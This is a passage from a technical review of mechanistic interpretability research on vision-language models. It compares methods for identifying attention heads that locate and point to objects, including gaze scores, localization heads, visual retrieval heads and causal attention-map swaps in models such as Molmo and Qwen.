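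For the remaining heads they calculate spatial entropy. They mark every image token whose weight is above the map's mean and join marked tokens that touch, including diagonally, into clusters. If cluster $n$ contains $|C_n|$ tokens, then

$$H = -\sum_{n} P(C_n)\log P(C_n), \qquad P(C_n) = \frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m |C_m|}$$

A map with one cluster has an entropy of 0. If 30 marked tokens form one cluster of 24 and another of 6, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is about 0.50 (with natural logarithms). Five clusters of 6 give about 1.61. For each picture, Kang and colleagues list the ten heads with the lowest entropy, then rank heads by how often each appears on these lists. They call the top-ranked heads "localization heads".

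Spatial entropy depends on the sizes of the clusters and not on where they are, so an attention sink can satisfy both criteria. If a head in LLaVA-1.5 puts 0.30 of its attention on one image token in the corner and spreads another 0.20 evenly over the rest of the picture, its total is 0.50, well above the threshold. Only the corner token exceeds the mean, so the entropy is 0. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't ensure that clusters form around what the text refers to, and they rely on selection frequency to remove heads that are compact only by accident. But a head that attends to the same corner in every picture would be selected every time. Gandikota and Bau, who adapted the released code, report that the code also removes heads that concentrate on the bottom row of the picture, which would exclude some of these heads.

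The better evidence comes from comparing the heads' attention maps with the true outlines of the objects. Among heads that appeared on at least 1 per cent of the lists, the maps of those with a higher selection frequency also overlapped more with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Kang and colleagues then combined the maps of the top three heads to draw a bounding box. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the box was correct for 87.2 per cent of the descriptions in RefCOCO's validation set. Selecting heads by total attention alone gave 23.9 per cent, and by entropy alone 31.3 per cent. Applying both criteria but choosing new heads for every picture gave 67.4 per cent, so consistency across pictures does help identify useful heads.

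The model's text may not give the locations that these maps show. On RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's text output gave the correct location for 2.9 per cent of the objects, while boxes drawn from three of its heads were correct for 82.3 per cent. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads may support the model's text only indirectly. So in a pointing model, a head can attend to the right object without supplying the location that the model writes as digits.

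A head can also have low entropy while attending to more than one object, because attention on two neighbouring objects can form a single cluster. When LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to find the third banana from the right in a row, one localization head was attending to both the third and fourth bananas.

### The gaze score

Gandikota and Bau selected heads by asking about different parts of the same picture. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of six comic panels and ran it six times, asking each time what was happening in the first panel from the left, the second, and so on. In each run they recorded attention at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer, and added it up within each panel. This produces a 6 by 6 matrix for every head. Its entry $A_{k,j}$ is the attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is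 the average of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{Gaze}_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{h}_{k,k}$$

In the general scheme, the attention source is the last prompt token, the target region is the panel in question, and the score uses the sum and the average. Unlike with localization heads, the target changes while the picture stays the same. The six rows come from separate runs with different questions, so the score doesn't measure how attention moves during an answer, although Gandikota and Bau describe their criterion as temporal.

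The score uses raw attention because rescaling each row to add up to one could give a perfect diagonal to a head that puts only a thousandth of its attention on the picture. With raw attention, such a head scores close to zero.

If a head ignores the question, all six rows of its matrix are the same, so the diagonal adds up to the head's total attention on the picture. That total can't exceed one, so the head's gaze score is at most 1/6, or about 0.17. Most of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.05 or less, but a few scored above 0.5 and must therefore follow the question. For heads that scored below 0.17, the score alone doesn't show whether they follow the question or just attend heavily to the whole strip.

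Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 36. In roughly the same layers, the vectors at the last position of the prompt separate into six groups according to which panel the question is about.

### Visual retrieval heads

Park and colleagues looked for a visual counterpart of retrieval heads. They gave a model a photograph and a description, asked it for the object's bounding box, and used the annotated box as the target region. To score each head, they summed its attention from the answer tokens to all image tokens that overlap the box, then averaged the result over examples. They define visual retrieval heads as a small set of heads that the model needs to find the image region a text refers to. In practice, they take the 20 heads with the highest scores, which make up 1.7 to 2.6 per cent of all heads in the models they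 studied, and test the set by masking it.

They chose this version after comparing eight, which differed in whether they used the prompt or the answer as the attention source, whether they took the sum or the argmax, and whether they combined examples by average or by selection frequency. For each version, the researchers masked the heads it selected and measured how far accuracy fell. The attention source made a large difference, while the other two choices made little.

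A head can rank near the top of its model while placing only a very small share of its attention on the target. In the four models for which Park and colleagues plotted the distribution, between 0 and 4 per cent of heads scored above 0.005. Every ranking also has a top 20 or a top 100, even if none of the model's heads specialise in the task.

The region sum has two biases that follow from its formula. It is higher for larger targets, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture puts 40 per cent of that attention on an object that fills 40 per cent of the picture. And if annotators mostly described prominent objects, a head that always attends to the most prominent object scores about as high as one that finds the described object.

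### How one head can pass and another fail

Four imaginary heads show how far the scores can diverge. Each reads from the last prompt token of a question about a six-panel strip.

| Head | Where it attends | Total on the picture | Gaze score | Region sum if the target is always panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 on the panel in question, 0.02 on each of the others | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 on panel 2 and 0.02 on each of the others, whatever the question | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
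| C | 0.12 on the panel in question, nothing on the others | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.15 on every panel, whatever the question | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Suppose panel 2 contains a large red balloon and head B always attends to it. If B's attention forms one cluster, B can qualify as a localization head. If the target is in panel 2 in every example, B's region sum also equals head A's. The gaze score clearly separates A from B. Head C follows the question every time, but its total of 0.12 is below the threshold that Kang and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their method would discard it before calculating its entropy.

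The gaze score can rank a head too high because it rewards raw attention even when that attention doesn't track the question. D's attention stays the same whatever the question, yet D ranks above C. Subtracting the average of the off-diagonal entries would correct this. If a head's six rows are identical, its diagonal and off-diagonal entries have the same average, so its corrected score is zero. With this correction, A would score 0.48, C would score 0.12, and B and D would score 0.

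### Why following a changing target is better evidence of search

In visual search, the target determines where to look. Head B attends to the same place for every question, so its attention reflects the picture rather than the task. Head A's attention shifts when only the question changes, so the change in the question must have caused the shift. The six-question design is therefore a small experiment on the model's input, whereas a high score on pictures with one target each shows only a correlation.

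How the question specifies the target matters, though. A head can follow "the third panel from the left" by position alone, without recognising anything in the panel. "Find the truck" gives no position, so the model has to compare the description with what the picture contains, which is closer to what psychologists mean by visual search. Pointing adds another difficulty, because when a user asks Molmo to point to every person in a photograph, the request fits all of them equally and doesn't determine which one comes next. Following a named target is therefore an easier test than the one a search head would have to pass.

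Gandikota and Bau's narration experiment is closer to pointing because no question names a panel. The heads they had selected with questions about single panels also followed the model's description of whole strips, forwards and in reverse, though these strips weren't used in the selection. This shows that the heads don't depend on the exact wording of the question used to select them and don't just sweep from left to right.

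The model's own text could also direct its attention, because the model tends to number the panels as it describes them. Once it has written "Panel 3", its output contains the same cue that the questions had provided. The close timing between attention and description could therefore arise whether attention moves to a panel before the model names it or afterwards. The researchers also recorded the heads' attention on a natural photograph without panels. Attention gathered in the upper left while the model described an easel, in the centre for a plant and in the upper right for a globe. These maps show that the heads track what the model is describing. Because the maps average attention over all the words about an object, they don't show whether it arrived before the model named the object.

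### Which heads a score finds

If several scores pick out the heads that locate objects, they should select roughly the same ones. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept the region sum and the average fixed and varied everything else that differed between Gandikota and Bau's method and that of Park and colleagues. The question was either ordinal ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck."). The attention source was the last prompt token, the words of the question or the generated answer. The corpus was either comic strips or strips made from six photographs. These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, each with its own top 100 heads.

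To find out how much disagreement comes from chance, Kadir and Sonntag split the data for each setting into two random halves and calculated the top 100 from each. They then compared settings using halves of the same size. This analysis covers ten of the settings and leaves out the two that combine ordinal questions with the generated answer.

| What differs between the two sets | Pairs compared | Median heads shared, out of 100 | Range |
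|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random half of the data | 10 | – | 96–99 |
| The corpus | 5 | 84 | 78–91 |
| The type of question | 4 | 55 | 35–79 |
| The attention source | 8 | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about 9 in a model with 1,152 heads, so even the lowest figures are well above chance. But when researchers change only the position where they read attention, typically about half of the heads they find are different. The first row shows that sampling noise can't explain this. Park and colleagues likewise found that five to ten examples were enough to recover nearly the same visual retrieval heads as 200. So two scores can both be very repeatable and still pick out different sets of heads because they use a different question or attention source.

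Reading attention from the last prompt token gives a different set of heads than reading it from the words of the question or the generated answer. Sets from the question and sets from the answer share 70 to 79 heads, but either kind shares only 36 to 51 with sets from the last prompt token. The type of question also matters more at the last prompt token. Kadir and Sonntag's sets for ordinal and referring questions shared 73 to 79 heads when attention was read from the words of the question, but only 35 to 37 when it was read from the last prompt token. The median overlap of 55 falls between the high and low ranges, so it isn't typical of any pair. Park and colleagues' scheme obscures the difference between the last prompt token and the words of the question because it counts both as input.

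This may be because the model does different things at the two positions. While reading either type of question, it has to work out which part of the picture the words refer to. At the last prompt token it has to start an answer, and the answers differ because one question asks what is happening and the other asks where something is. The heads that attend most to pictures in general make up 61 to 63 of the 100 heads in the sets from referring questions and the last prompt token, but only 38 to 48 in the sets from the words of the question. Part of this difference may arise because Kadir and Sonntag also measured general attention at the last prompt token.

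Kadir and Sonntag also combined the two published methods, keeping the ordinal questions of the gaze score but reading attention from the words of the question. The resulting top 20 heads overlapped less with the original gaze-style set (7 heads) than with two sets in the style of visual retrieval heads, one scored from the question's words (10 heads) and one from the generated answer (14 heads). Each comparison comes from a single run, and they did not measure how much the overlaps vary by chance.

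Different criteria select different heads even when the question, attention source and corpus stay the same. Gandikota and Bau applied three criteria to the same comic strips and the same last prompt token: their gaze score, the procedure for localization heads, and one for "image heads", which attend to the picture much more than other heads in their layer. The top 10 heads by gaze score and the top 10 by the localization procedure had one head in common, and the other pairs of top-10 sets had none. Pairs of top-100 sets shared between 26 and 43 heads, and 13 heads were in all three. Three random sets of 100 would share less than one head on average, so the criteria are related, but they measure different things.

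Agreement between sets of heads can also depend on how many heads the researcher keeps. Kadir and Sonntag used referring questions and the question's words to find one set on comics and another on photographs, then compared the two. The single best head was the same in both. Overlap fell to about a third among the top three to eight heads, and was 80 to 85 per cent from about 40 heads onwards. A claim about the three best heads, the number Kang and colleagues used, can therefore be much less stable than a claim about the best 100.

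For other models, the overlap between the gaze-style and a retrieval-style top 100 ranged from 25 to 86 heads. The higher figures may partly reflect chance, because a random set of 100 shared as many as 76 heads with the gaze-style set in one model. Chance overlap is large when a model has few heads. In a model with 128 heads, for example, two random sets of 100 would share about 78.

The top-scoring heads may vary less between models than between scoring methods. Park and colleagues compared models built on the same language model but with different image encoders, connectors and fine-tuning, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The highest-scoring heads were in similar places in both, and the top 20 overlapped substantially. This suggests that the language model largely determines which heads can take on the role. But the researchers used the same score for both models, so the overlap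 doesn't show that only one set of heads can fill the role.

The "visual heads" reported for a model are therefore the heads that rank highest for a certain type of question, read at certain positions, on certain pictures. Kadir and Sonntag recommend that researchers state all three, and the results on criteria and set sizes suggest stating those as well. The choice of position also affected masking tests in Qwen3-VL-8B, where masking the heads found from the words of the question reduced accuracy more than masking those found at the last prompt token. Two sets with low overlap could still belong to the same mechanism, since the heads they share might account for most of its effect.

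None of the twelve settings requires the model to write the coordinates of several objects that fit the same description. Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads are plausible candidates for search heads in a pointing model, but the question and the attention source have a large effect, so it is risky to assume that they are the same heads.

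## Swapping attention between two objects to find search heads

A head's score shows where it attends, but the model might output the same coordinates if the head attended elsewhere. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this in Molmo-7B-D by changing the model's attention while it pointed.

### The swap

The researchers let the model write its list of points normally and picked two of them, A and B, at random. They then went back to where the model writes A's coordinates and replaced the attention map there with the map for B. Everything else stayed the same, so if attention supplies the location, B's coordinates should become more probable and A's less so. They ran the test layer by layer and then head by head.

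The formula for the head output shows what a swap changes. Write $a_j$ and $b_j$ for a head's weights on image token $j$ at the moments when the model writes A and B. If the researcher replaces all the weights on the image, the part of the head output that comes from the picture changes as follows:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j v_j \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{j \in \text{image}} b_j v_j$$

The values $v_j$ are the same in both sums, because the text can't change Molmo's image tokens. While the model writes A, the head therefore passes on what it read from the picture when the model wrote B. That includes B's position, colour, shape and anything else the image tokens there contain. If the coordinates shift, something the head reads at B's location influences the digits, but the swap doesn't show what.

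### The causal mediation score

Logits are the scores that the model gives the entries in its vocabulary before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Write $f$ for the logits in the normal run and $f^*$ for the logits after the swap. Let $y_A$ be the token that the model normally writes for A, and $y_B$ the token that it should write if the swap moves it to B. The causal mediation score is

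$$s = \big(f^*[y_B] - f^*[y_A]\big) + \big(f[y_A] - f[y_B]\big)$$

The first bracket is how far B's token leads A's after the swap, which is negative if A's token is still ahead. The second bracket is how far A's token leads B's in the normal run. Together they measure how far the swap moves the gap between the two tokens in B's favour.

Suppose the normal logits are 12 for A's token and 8 for B's. The second bracket is then 4 in every case.

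| Effect of the swap | Logit for A | Logit for B | Score | More probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | −4 + 4 = 0 | A, by a factor of 55 |
| Partial shift | 11 | 10 | −1 + 4 = 3 | A, by a factor of 2.7 |
| Full shift | 9 | 11 | 2 + 4 = 6 | B, by a factor of 7.4 |

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a score of $s$ multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^s$. Here A's original lead is 4, so a score of 3 makes B about 20 times more probable relative to A, but the model still writes A's digit. The output changes only when the score exceeds the lead. A layer can therefore have a reliably positive score even if the model still writes A's coordinates after most swaps.

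The score also rises when a swap damages the model. If both logits fall, to 5 for A and 4 for B, the score is again 3, even though B's token has gained nothing. Damage that makes the two tokens equally probable gives a score of 4, which is A's original lead. B's token has overtaken A's only if the score is higher than that. Researchers could separate damage from the effect of attending to B by reporting each logit, or by swapping in the map of a third object, C. If B's token gains as much from C's map as from B's own, the gain is not due to attention to B.

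The formula comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, who credit it to earlier work. They studied how Llama3-70B, a text-only model, completes sequences that follow a pattern such as ABA or ABB. Haputhanthri and colleagues call their version modified, but it is algebraically the same. Yang and colleagues replaced a head's whole output with its output from another prompt, whereas the map swap changes only where the head attends.

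### Results for Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL

In Molmo-7B-D the score peaked sharply in layer 19, the layer with the lowest alignment error. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested the layers at a significance level of 0.05/27, or about 0.00185, using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual level by the number of tests. Without the correction, 27 independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 75 per cent of the time. The language model has 28 layers, so the researchers presumably left one out.

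The two measures agree, which links the observation to a causal effect, but they aren't fully independent. Swapping two attention maps can have an effect only if the maps differ, so a layer that attends to the picture in the same way for A and B will score zero, even if the model can't point without it. The swap therefore favours layers whose attention follows the objects, and these layers also have a low alignment error. It would miss a layer that uses the text to determine which object comes next.

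Swapping the maps of single heads then identified the search heads, a set in layer 19 that significantly affected the coordinates. Haputhanthri and colleagues don't report correcting this test for multiple comparisons. For 784 heads, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. About 39 heads would pass by chance at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, and one or two would pass at the threshold used for layers. Chance alone would scatter these heads across the model, so it doesn't easily explain a cluster in layer 19. The result for layer 19 as a whole also survives a correction, so at least some of its heads must contribute. It is less certain which individual heads belong on the list.

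Activation patching finds components that affect the output directly or indirectly, according to *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), so a head on the list need not act on the digits itself. A search head might add location information that the last layers turn into digits, or it might redirect the attention of heads in later layers, which then read the location themselves.

Haputhanthri and colleagues repeated the head-level analysis on Qwen2.5-VL and again found search heads. They made 37 replacements across 13 images, using about three random pairs of points per image. Pairs from the same image share objects and text, so the 37 replacements are not independent tests. A test that averages the scores within each image and checks only whether each average is positive can't give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^{13}$, or about 0.0002, which is too large to pass a correction for testing 784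 heads. A test that uses the size of the scores can give smaller p-values, but it relies on assumptions about their distribution that are hard to check with 13 images. The repeat is good enough for ranking heads and choosing which ones to mask, but it is weaker evidence that a particular head has an effect.

Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-7B-D are also closely related, because both use language models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Repeating the map swap on a VLM with an unrelated language model would be more informative. No other group seems to have repeated it on either model. Some VLMs may not have search heads. Gandikota and Bau found no set of heads comparable to their gaze heads in model families that keep the image encoder frozen during training.

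### The digit that the score compares

The score compares two tokens, but a coordinate has several, and Haputhanthri and colleagues don't specify which one they use. Suppose the score uses the first digit, and A's horizontal coordinate is 38.3. If B's is 71.0, the score compares 3 with 7. If B's is 31.7, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 3, so both brackets are zero and the score is 0 regardless of the swap's effect.

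Two positions drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100 share their first digit about 11 per cent of the time. This probably happens more often in real photographs, because people stand in groups and objects sit on top of one another. Counting pairs that share a first digit as zeros would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Comparing the second digit solves the problem for 38.3 and 31.7, where an 8 competes with a 1, but creates a new one for 38.3 and 71.0. By then the model has already written A's 3, so adding B's second digit would make 31, where there may be no object. The model would be unlikely to write that digit even if the swap had fully moved it to B. It is cleanest to compare the first digit that differs between the two coordinates, whose position varies from pair to pair.

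Logits for digits also don't measure distance. The positions 39.9 and 40.1 are almost the same but start with different digits, while 40.1 and 49.9 are nearly ten units apart but start with the same digit. A researcher could instead let the model write the whole coordinate after the swap and measure how much closer it is to B than before. Haputhanthri and colleagues show some such complete answers, but they use them to study how the model continues its list. A systematic measurement would show whether swaps usually move the point all the way to B or only part of the way.

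### Fitting one map into another moment

If B comes later in the list than A, the attention weights for B include weights on words the model hadn't yet written when it reached A. The image tokens are in the same positions both times, so the natural solution is to swap only the weights on the image. But a head may not give the image the same total weight each time.

Suppose a head places 0.30 of its attention on the image and 0.70 on the text at A, and 0.60 on the image at B. If the researcher pastes B's image weights next to A's text weights, the total is 1.30, but softmax weights must sum to 1. Dividing everything by 1.30 puts 0.46 on the image and 0.54 on the text. Scaling B's image map down to A's image total instead leaves 0.30 on the image. The head attends to the same place in all three versions, but twice as strongly in the first as in the last. A head could therefore score higher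 partly because the swap amplified its attention as well as moving it. Haputhanthri and colleagues don't describe how they matched the maps, or how they paired tokens when one coordinate is longer than the other, as with 9.5 and 38.3.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) changed the keys and let the model recalculate its attention from them, so the weights still added up to one. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a picture with four coloured shapes in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions across many pictures, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. This exchanged the part of the keys that encodes position. In layers 21 to 28, the swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective at making the model give the other object's colour.

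The same change was far less effective when Assouel and colleagues applied it to all layers. Earlier layers may use the same keys to locate the named shape, and swapping them there too could then partly cancel the effect of the swap in later layers. A weak result from a broad intervention therefore doesn't show that attention is unimportant.

Swapping a map also leaves the rest of the model generating A. When a researcher swaps the maps of layer 19, earlier layers have already processed A as usual, and later layers can attend to A again. When the researcher swaps a single head, the other 27 heads in its layer also keep A's maps. The output then reflects a conflict between two locations that may never arise in normal use. A head that matters might score low because the others outweigh it, or a head might score high because the mixture disrupts later layers. Swapping groups of heads together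 would reduce the first problem.

### Separating location from other information

A patch is more informative when each kind of information it might carry leads to a different answer. Yang and colleagues therefore used two sets of prompts. In one set, the same token played a different role in the pattern, and in the other, the pattern stayed the same while the tokens changed places. Heads that represented the role responded to the first change, and heads that represented the token responded to the second. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 prompts, then disabled the top heads on 20 new ones to test whether the model needed them, since a successful patch shows only that a head can change the answer.

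Assouel and colleagues used the same approach to separate an object's location from its features. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B a picture with two objects and a caption that described one of them, then patched head outputs at the last word before the second description. In one condition, the outputs came from a picture in which the objects had traded places. Patching heads that carried location should then make the model describe the wrong object, and the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In the other condition, the outputs came from a picture with a different object at the target position. Patching heads that carried features should then make the model name the new object's colour, and these heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27. Each result is an average over 50 samples.

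The heads that carried location attended mainly to the words about the previous object, while the heads that carried features attended to the picture. This matters for the search heads because Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D use the same type of language model, and layer 19 lies within the range for location. If Molmo has similar heads, some that determine the next location may hardly attend to the picture while the model generates text. Swapping image maps wouldn't detect these heads, and might only detect heads that read from a location other heads have already determined.

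*How VLMs Plan What's Next* comes closest to a follow-up, although it uses a different model and task. Its pictures are strips of panels, each showing a letter inside a shape, and Qwen3-VL-8B has to name the letter inside a given shape. The researchers copied internal states from a source run into a target run with a different picture and question. They chose each pair of runs so that the target's answer would show what the copied states carried. If they carried the requested shape, the model gives the letter inside that shape in the target picture. If they carried a location, it gives the letter at that location in the target picture. If they carried a finished answer, it gives the source's letter.

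When the researchers copied the whole residual stream at the colon before the answer, copying at layers up to 20 left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. In layers 23 to 29 the copy transferred a location, and from layer 30 it transferred the finished letter in at least 95 per cent of cases. In a pointing task these last two outcomes would look identical, because B's location and B's answer are the same digits. Swapping only the attention weights on the image has the advantage that it can't transfer digits the model had already worked out for B.

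The study also selected heads more strictly. The researchers ranked all 1,152 heads by patching them one at a time on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 pairs to decide how many to keep, and measured the effect on 500 new pairs. Patching 16 heads from layers 15 to 21 together, at the word for the shape, moved the answer to the source's location in 85.9 per cent of cases. Patching 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1 per cent. Heads chosen by their causal effect also worked better for later reading the panel's content than heads chosen by where they attend.

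So in this model, the 16 heads determine the location while the model processes the question, and other heads use it when the model begins its answer. The map swap in Molmo can't rule out that Molmo works the same way, because the swap takes place only after the model has begun to write a particular point.

### Causal mediation for bounding boxes

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, applied causal mediation to a related task, in which a model writes the corner coordinates of a box around a named object. They studied LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and InternVL-3.5 8B. They used software to make a copy of each photograph with the object removed and the background filled in. They kept only pairs in which the models recognised the object in the original and didn't report it in the copy, which excludes objects that a model guesses from the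 scene.

For the head analysis they used 50 of these images. They ran the model on both versions, then copied one head's activations at all prompt tokens from the run with the object into the run without it. They measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more probable. The mediation fraction is the share of the gap that the head closes:

$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}$$

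If the perplexity is 20 without the object, 4 with it and 12 after the patch, the fraction is 0.5. If the patch instead raises the perplexity to 24, the fraction is −0.25. Unlike the score for search heads, this measure covers the whole answer, so it works even when two boxes share a leading digit. The researchers excluded brackets and other fixed characters, which the model predicts almost perfectly anyway.

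Removing an object from the image also removes its identity, features and location, so a head that carries any of these can close part of the gap. In the Molmo swaps, A and B are both present and usually fit the same description, so the comparison is more specific to which of them the model points to. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also patched the model while it processed the prompt, whereas Haputhanthri and colleagues patched it while it wrote the answer.

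Most heads had mediation fractions near zero. Those with clear effects were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. The researchers also measured mediation fractions for a classification question, which asked whether the object was in the image. Among the ten heads with the highest fractions for each task, the tasks shared two in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Among the top 50, they shared 20 in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on largely distinct heads. But these models have between about 1,000 and 1,600 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share only about two. Because the actual overlap is much larger, "partly distinct" seems a fairer description.

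Many heads had negative fractions, especially in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that some activations from one version of the picture are incompatible with the other version. A map swap could also create incompatibilities, even though the picture doesn't change.

They then removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked heads by setting their output to zero. This reduced localization accuracy far more than removing control heads, which had fractions near zero. The control heads didn't have to come from the same layers as the highest-ranked heads, however, so some of the difference may reflect how important those layers are in general. Removing the heads for classification also hurt localization badly, even though few of them ranked high for localization. The researchers take this as evidence that the model first identifies an object and then locates it.

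Further experiments changed the image tokens before they entered the language model. The table gives localization accuracy in per cent, averaged over three thresholds for overlap with the true box.

| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average vector | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| 16 per cent of all tokens, chosen at random, replaced | 33.7 | 43.8 | 70.5 |
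| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Tokens shuffled over the whole picture | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The information about the box is thus concentrated in the tokens that cover the object. To test whether these tokens also determine the box's size, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into the area around it. The boxes grew about as much as the area filled with object tokens, even though its contents were jumbled. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that the object's tokens together mark its extent and their arrangement matters little. The shuffling results support the claim about arrangement well for LLaVA, but shuffling tokens within the object cut InternVL's accuracy almost in half.

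Like Molmo, InternVL receives a low-resolution overview and detailed crops. Removing the object's tokens from the overview lowered InternVL's localization accuracy by 36.4 points, while removing them from the crops lowered it by 9.7. If Molmo also relies mainly on its overview for location, swapping the attention weights on the overview alone should produce most of the shift in the coordinates. Researchers could test this by swapping the weights on the overview and on the crops separately.

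Heads that help a model output an object's location may not help it answer every question about space. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL to compare drawing a box with judging how two objects relate, such as which is on the left. Each task relied on a small set of heads, and the two sets overlapped little. When they replaced the target object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy at locating the object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 per cent, while its accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 per cent. Accuracy on relations also hardly changed in LLaVA-7B, but it was only 24.8 per cent before the replacement, no better than guessing among four options.

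## Whether the sequence of looks amounts to a search procedure

Map swaps show that attention influences which object Molmo-7B-D points to at a given step, but a search also has to get from one object to the next. Attention maps that match the coordinates show only that a head attends to the reported object. If another component had already selected that object, even a successful swap does not show that the head selects it. Because a search procedure would govern the whole list, researchers have to change one step and then observe which object comes next, whether the model returns to objects it has already pointed to, and when it stops.

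### Three swaps

Haputhanthri and colleagues ran this kind of test on Molmo. They chose an earlier point A and a later point B in the model's list, and gave the model B's map while it wrote A, A's map while it wrote B, or both. They then let it finish the list.

Take a row of six objects that the model normally points to in order, with object 2 as A and object 4 as B. The behaviour that the researchers describe would produce these lists:

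| Swap | Objects the model points to |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Map for object 4 during the second point | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Map for object 2 during the fourth point | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Both | 1, 4, 5, 2, 6 |

When the researchers put the later map in the earlier step, the model skips 2 and 3 and continues from 4. When they put the earlier map in the later step, it points to 2 again but then resumes at 4. When they exchange the two maps, the model goes from 4 to 5, returns to 2 because the later step now has the earlier map, and then continues from the furthest object it has reached. Their description leaves open whether it repeats 5 before moving on to 6.

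Haputhanthri and colleagues infer that the model has an intrinsic order, since it moves on to 5 after landing on 4. They also infer that it keeps a record of the objects it has counted, since it doesn't go to 3 after pointing to 2 again. The table shows how much the swaps can establish by comparing the objects that simple rules predict after the points in each column heading.

| Rule for the next object | After 1, 4 | After 1, 2, 3, 2 | After 1, 4, 5, 2 |
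|---|---|---|---|
| Use the number of the step | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the object after the last one written | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the first object not yet written | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Take the nearest unwritten object after the last one | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Take the object after the furthest one written | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Reported behaviour | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Only the furthest-object rule fits all three results. It requires only a single position, not a list of visited objects, so the swaps may not fully support the description "a record of objects". The exchange of maps is the only swap that distinguishes this rule from the nearest-unwritten rule.

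The evidence consists of examples. Haputhanthri and colleagues sampled several pairs of points at random, and their figure marks the normal order on two images and illustrates each swap. They don't report how many pairs they tried, how often the lists followed the pattern, or which layers' maps they replaced. The examples show that Molmo can behave this way, but they could have been found whether the pattern held in 95 per cent of cases or in 40 per cent.

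### An order learned from the training lists

The order of the looks could come from the training data, since Deitke and colleagues trained Molmo on sorted, numbered points. Any model that had learned this format would show an order whether or not it searched, so the order is not evidence of a search strategy. The model would still need some way to work out which object comes next.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen2.5-VL models on sorted lists, except for one model that they trained on shuffled lists. They describe the order as top-down and left to right, although their printed examples are sorted by horizontal coordinate. In a list sorted this way, the last horizontal coordinate shows how far across the image the model has got.

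Clark and colleagues wrote a version of the furthest-object rule into the software that generates MolmoPoint's answers, so the model can only select image tokens at or after those it has already selected. They also prevented it from choosing exactly the same spot twice, because when it did, it was almost always pointing to the same thing again. MolmoPoint had therefore not fully learned to avoid repeats during training.

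A similar order appears when a model writes no coordinates. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports that when shapes were scattered over a blank canvas, Qwen3-VL-8B listed the letters inside them in strict left-to-right order only 8.3 per cent of the time. It mostly went row by row from the top, as if reading text, and a simple rule for grouping shapes into rows reproduced 79.7 per cent of its lists. The prompt could also change the order. When the researchers asked for a strip of panels from right to left, the model gave them in that order, and blocking 16 heads from attending to that instruction restored the usual direction in 98.4 per cent of cases. Haputhanthri and colleagues did not test whether the prompt can change the order in Molmo.

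### A record in the text

The apparent record could come from the text. A map swap changes the coordinates that the model writes, and these stay in its input for the rest of the list. After the model has written points for objects 1, 2, 3 and 2, the furthest coordinates in the text are those of object 3. A model that looked for the first object beyond those coordinates would continue with object 4, regardless of where its heads had attended.

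*How VLMs Plan What's Next* points out that what a transformer computes in one layer can reach later tokens only in a higher layer. If Molmo stored a record in layer 19 and updated it at every point, it would run out of layers after fewer than ten points. It must therefore rebuild the record from the tokens it has already written. However, the vector at a written digit can also contain other information, such as what heads read from the image at that position. Molmo could therefore rebuild the record from the digits as numbers or from information about the object it attended to while writing them.

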